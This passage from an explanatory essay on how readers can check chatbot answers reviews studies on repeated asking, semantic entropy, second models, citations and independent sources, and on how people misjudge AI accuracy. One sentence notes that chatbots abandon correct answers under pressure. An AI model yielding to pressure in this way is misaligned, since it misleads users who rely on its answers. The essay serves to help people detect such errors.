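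When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the method gave the wrong answer higher entropy 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Chance would give 50%, and a version that compared exact wording scored 69%. The method also raised some false alarms, as when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the software treated these as different answers. The models tested are now old.

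For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested claims one at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online. Software turned each claim into questions, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and compared the answers with the original claim. This method found errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. A reader can do the same by hand by asking a question such as "How long is the Pequonnock River?" in a new conversation and comparing the answer with the original claim.

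Asking a question repeatedly does not expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that stayed the same in 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many that stayed the same. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, was roughly as good as chance at telling these consistent errors from right answers. That result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers selected errors on which every attempt agreed. The effect of size is more worrying because it suggests that repeated asking will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

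In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. Its most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its attempts agreed, so strong agreement made that answer barely more likely to be right. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when that model reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was then right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of its attempts agreed.

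These questions offer only four options, so wrong answers can easily match. Guesses at a river's length can vary much more. Ding's results fit this, because agreement was a better guide to whether an answer was correct on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers. But if a chatbot uses search and finds the same false page every time, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking, its wrong answers will all match.

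### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

In the Colombian law test, however, when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

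The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is low partly because Llama answered some questions correctly or inconsistently, while the Colombian 87% covers only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have only three wrong answers, and one of them may be especially plausible.

Manrique and colleagues note that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer. But on 98.7% of four-option questions, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right, so the figure doesn't support their conclusion.

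The choice of second model matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an underlying design. More accurate models also share more of their errors. Agreement between two leading chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

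Models can also check one another's answers by challenging them. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), other models gave a different answer with a supporting passage, and the first model had to decline the question if such challenges usually changed its answer. In tests on older models, this method and a cooperative version improved decisions about when to decline by up to 19.3% over the best existing method. A reader could challenge a chatbot in the same way, but chatbots also abandon correct answers under pressure, so a changed answer does not show that the first one was wrong.

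### Opening the citation and finding another source

Readers can check directly whether a cited page supports a claim by opening it. Xu and colleagues classified 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews as unsupported, and readers could have found many of these by checking the full pages. The page also shows who published it and when.

If an answer names a source without linking to it, the reader has to find out whether the source exists and then read it. In the Colombian test, only about half of the laws and other legal rules the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rules or did not exist.

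Opening a cited link does not help when the page itself is false. Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles. A reader who followed the links could have taken the articles as confirmation.

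A second source can expose both problems if it is independent. Checking the watershed plan would reveal the online encyclopedia's error about the Pequonnock's drainage area, but checking the fishing website would not, because it copies the encyclopedia. Signs of copying include shared wording and a footnote that leads back to the first source. The journal article that mentioned bixonimania cited one of the hoax papers, so it only appeared to be independent confirmation of the disease.

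When two sources disagree, the reader can sometimes decide between them by plausibility alone, as with the encyclopedia's 80 acres. Otherwise, a primary source, such as a survey or an official record, is usually the best place to look. If a claim has only one source, the reader can still use it by naming that source, so that others can judge the claim.

These experiments measured how well software finds errors, not how many errors people find when they open links or look for another source. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it tested people. Those who were familiar with a problem could check an AI's answer without help. Those who had no idea how to solve it did better when the AI gave points for and against its answer than when they saw the answer alone. They were also less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw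 a summary of the AI's reasoning. Asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer may therefore help a reader who doesn't know the subject, though the objections come from the same model and may also be wrong.

### Familiar subjects are a poor test

People naturally judge a chatbot by the answers they can check. Many of those concern well-known subjects, on which models make the fewest errors.

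Suppose one chatbot is right about famous subjects 95% of the time and obscure ones 90% of the time, while another scores 95% and 50%. A reader who doesn't know which one they are using can learn much more from its answers about obscure subjects. The first chatbot would answer five out of five such questions correctly 59% of the time, and the second only 3%. Ten right answers about famous subjects are equally likely from either chatbot, so they don't help the reader identify it.

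A reader can run this test on an obscure subject they know well, such as a local club, a former employer or their own published work. Illingworth caught Claude's invented finding this way. The result is only a rough guide to other obscure subjects, since GPT-5's precision was 50% for little-known rivers and 63% for little-known disasters.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers set a different accuracy for each task. People who rated the system 10 points more accurate at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates about half as much as the evidence justified. They could see how the system performed, but someone asking about an obscure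 river may never learn that the answer was wrong, so a misplaced first impression could last longer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates.

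The researchers then used nearly 19,000 of these judgements to predict which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because a few good answers led people to trust them with questions the models could not answer. This finding is based on survey answers rather than observed use, and the models are now old.

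A model's record on familiar subjects can still help a reader choose between models. In the Colombian test, the models that did best on multiple choice also tended to write the best answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the multiple-choice scores were much higher than the written-answer scores, so they were a poor guide to how far to trust a model.

### Will better models and search make this unnecessary?

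One objection is that these precautions are out of date because chatbots have improved since 2023 and 2024. Models now store more facts, some decline far more of the questions they can't answer, and search can find documents that no model has memorised, such as a watershed plan. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Many answers to civic questions were also accurate in Full Fact's ten-week test.

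For many everyday questions, the subject affects the risk of error too little to change what the reader should do. If a strong model with search has a 2% chance of being wrong about a small river and the answer hardly matters, checking it is a waste of time.

The objection is weaker where the sources are the problem. A better model can recognise more jokes, advertisements and absurd figures, but it can't find a second account of a council meeting that only one reporter attended, or tell that a plausible page is wrong from that page alone. The propaganda test doesn't settle this, because NPR and NewsGuard had already identified the stories as false, and debunkings may have been available to the chatbots. Google-style AI summaries above search results also did worse than the chatbots, so the benefit depends on which product someone uses.

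Better models may also change which checks are worth making. As models make fewer guesses that change from one answer to the next, asking the same question again will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. A larger share will come from misconceptions that models have in common, or from pages that are false, outdated or the only ones available. To catch those errors, a reader needs an independent source, which is hardest to find for a niche subject.
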